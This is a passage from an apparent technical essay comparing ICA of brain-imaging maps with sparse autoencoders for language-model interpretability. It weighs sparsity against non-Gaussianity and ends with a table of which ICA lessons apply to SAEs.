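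The small rectangles are also weaker evidence for sparsity than they appear. The background values follow a logistic distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of 1.2. Adding a small active area lowers this to between 0.8 and 0.9. ICA could have separated these maps without any active areas, because the backgrounds were independent and non-Gaussian.

Calhoun and colleagues are more convincing about the simulations, but their sources were always independent, so we can't tell from their results what ICA does with dependent brain maps. They also did not repeat the wedge experiment. Non-Gaussianity could explain that experiment's results too, since adding inactive voxels makes the active area a smaller share of its map and raises the map's kurtosis.

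The dispute suggests caution in interpreting ICA's success on language models. A rare feature is both sparse and strongly non-Gaussian, so an algorithm that optimizes for either property may recover it. The interpretable components in Liu and Han's experiments are therefore not evidence that a model's features are independent.

An SAE's threshold can discard faint but useful information, just as thresholding can in ICA maps of brain scans. In another analysis, Daubechies and colleagues used these maps to identify which of eight kinds of image a person was viewing. Even without the voxels that responded most strongly to the kinds being compared, they identified the right kind 73% of the time with FastICA and 80% with Infomax. Keeping only the highest values in each map, as researchers usually do, would have removed more than 60% of the remaining, weaker voxels and greatly reduced accuracy.

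### Which lessons apply to sparse dictionaries

| Lesson from ICA | Does it apply to SAEs? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sources that always occur in fixed proportion look like one source | Carries over | They contribute along a single combined direction |
| Sources that occur together may come out as mutually exclusive events | Carries over, but is correctable | SAE latents can be correlated if L0 is high enough |
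| Discarding low-variance directions can delete a weak source | Carries over | No later step can restore the missing direction |
| Strength does not matter without noise | Reverses | Squared error weights each feature by its energy |
| Enough data can reveal a faint, fairly common source | Reverses | The sparsity penalty sets a minimum amplitude |
| The background limits how faint a detectable source can be | Partly reverses | Learning other features can remove some of the background |
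| There can be no more recoverable sources than dimensions | Does not apply | The limit is on how many features are active at once |
| Source directions must be orthogonal after whitening | Does not apply | Decoder directions can overlap |
| One linear filter can cancel all the other sources | Does not apply | The best filter depends on which features are active |
| Bias is the distance from the true source | Applies only to synthetic data | Nobody has a list of true features for a real model |
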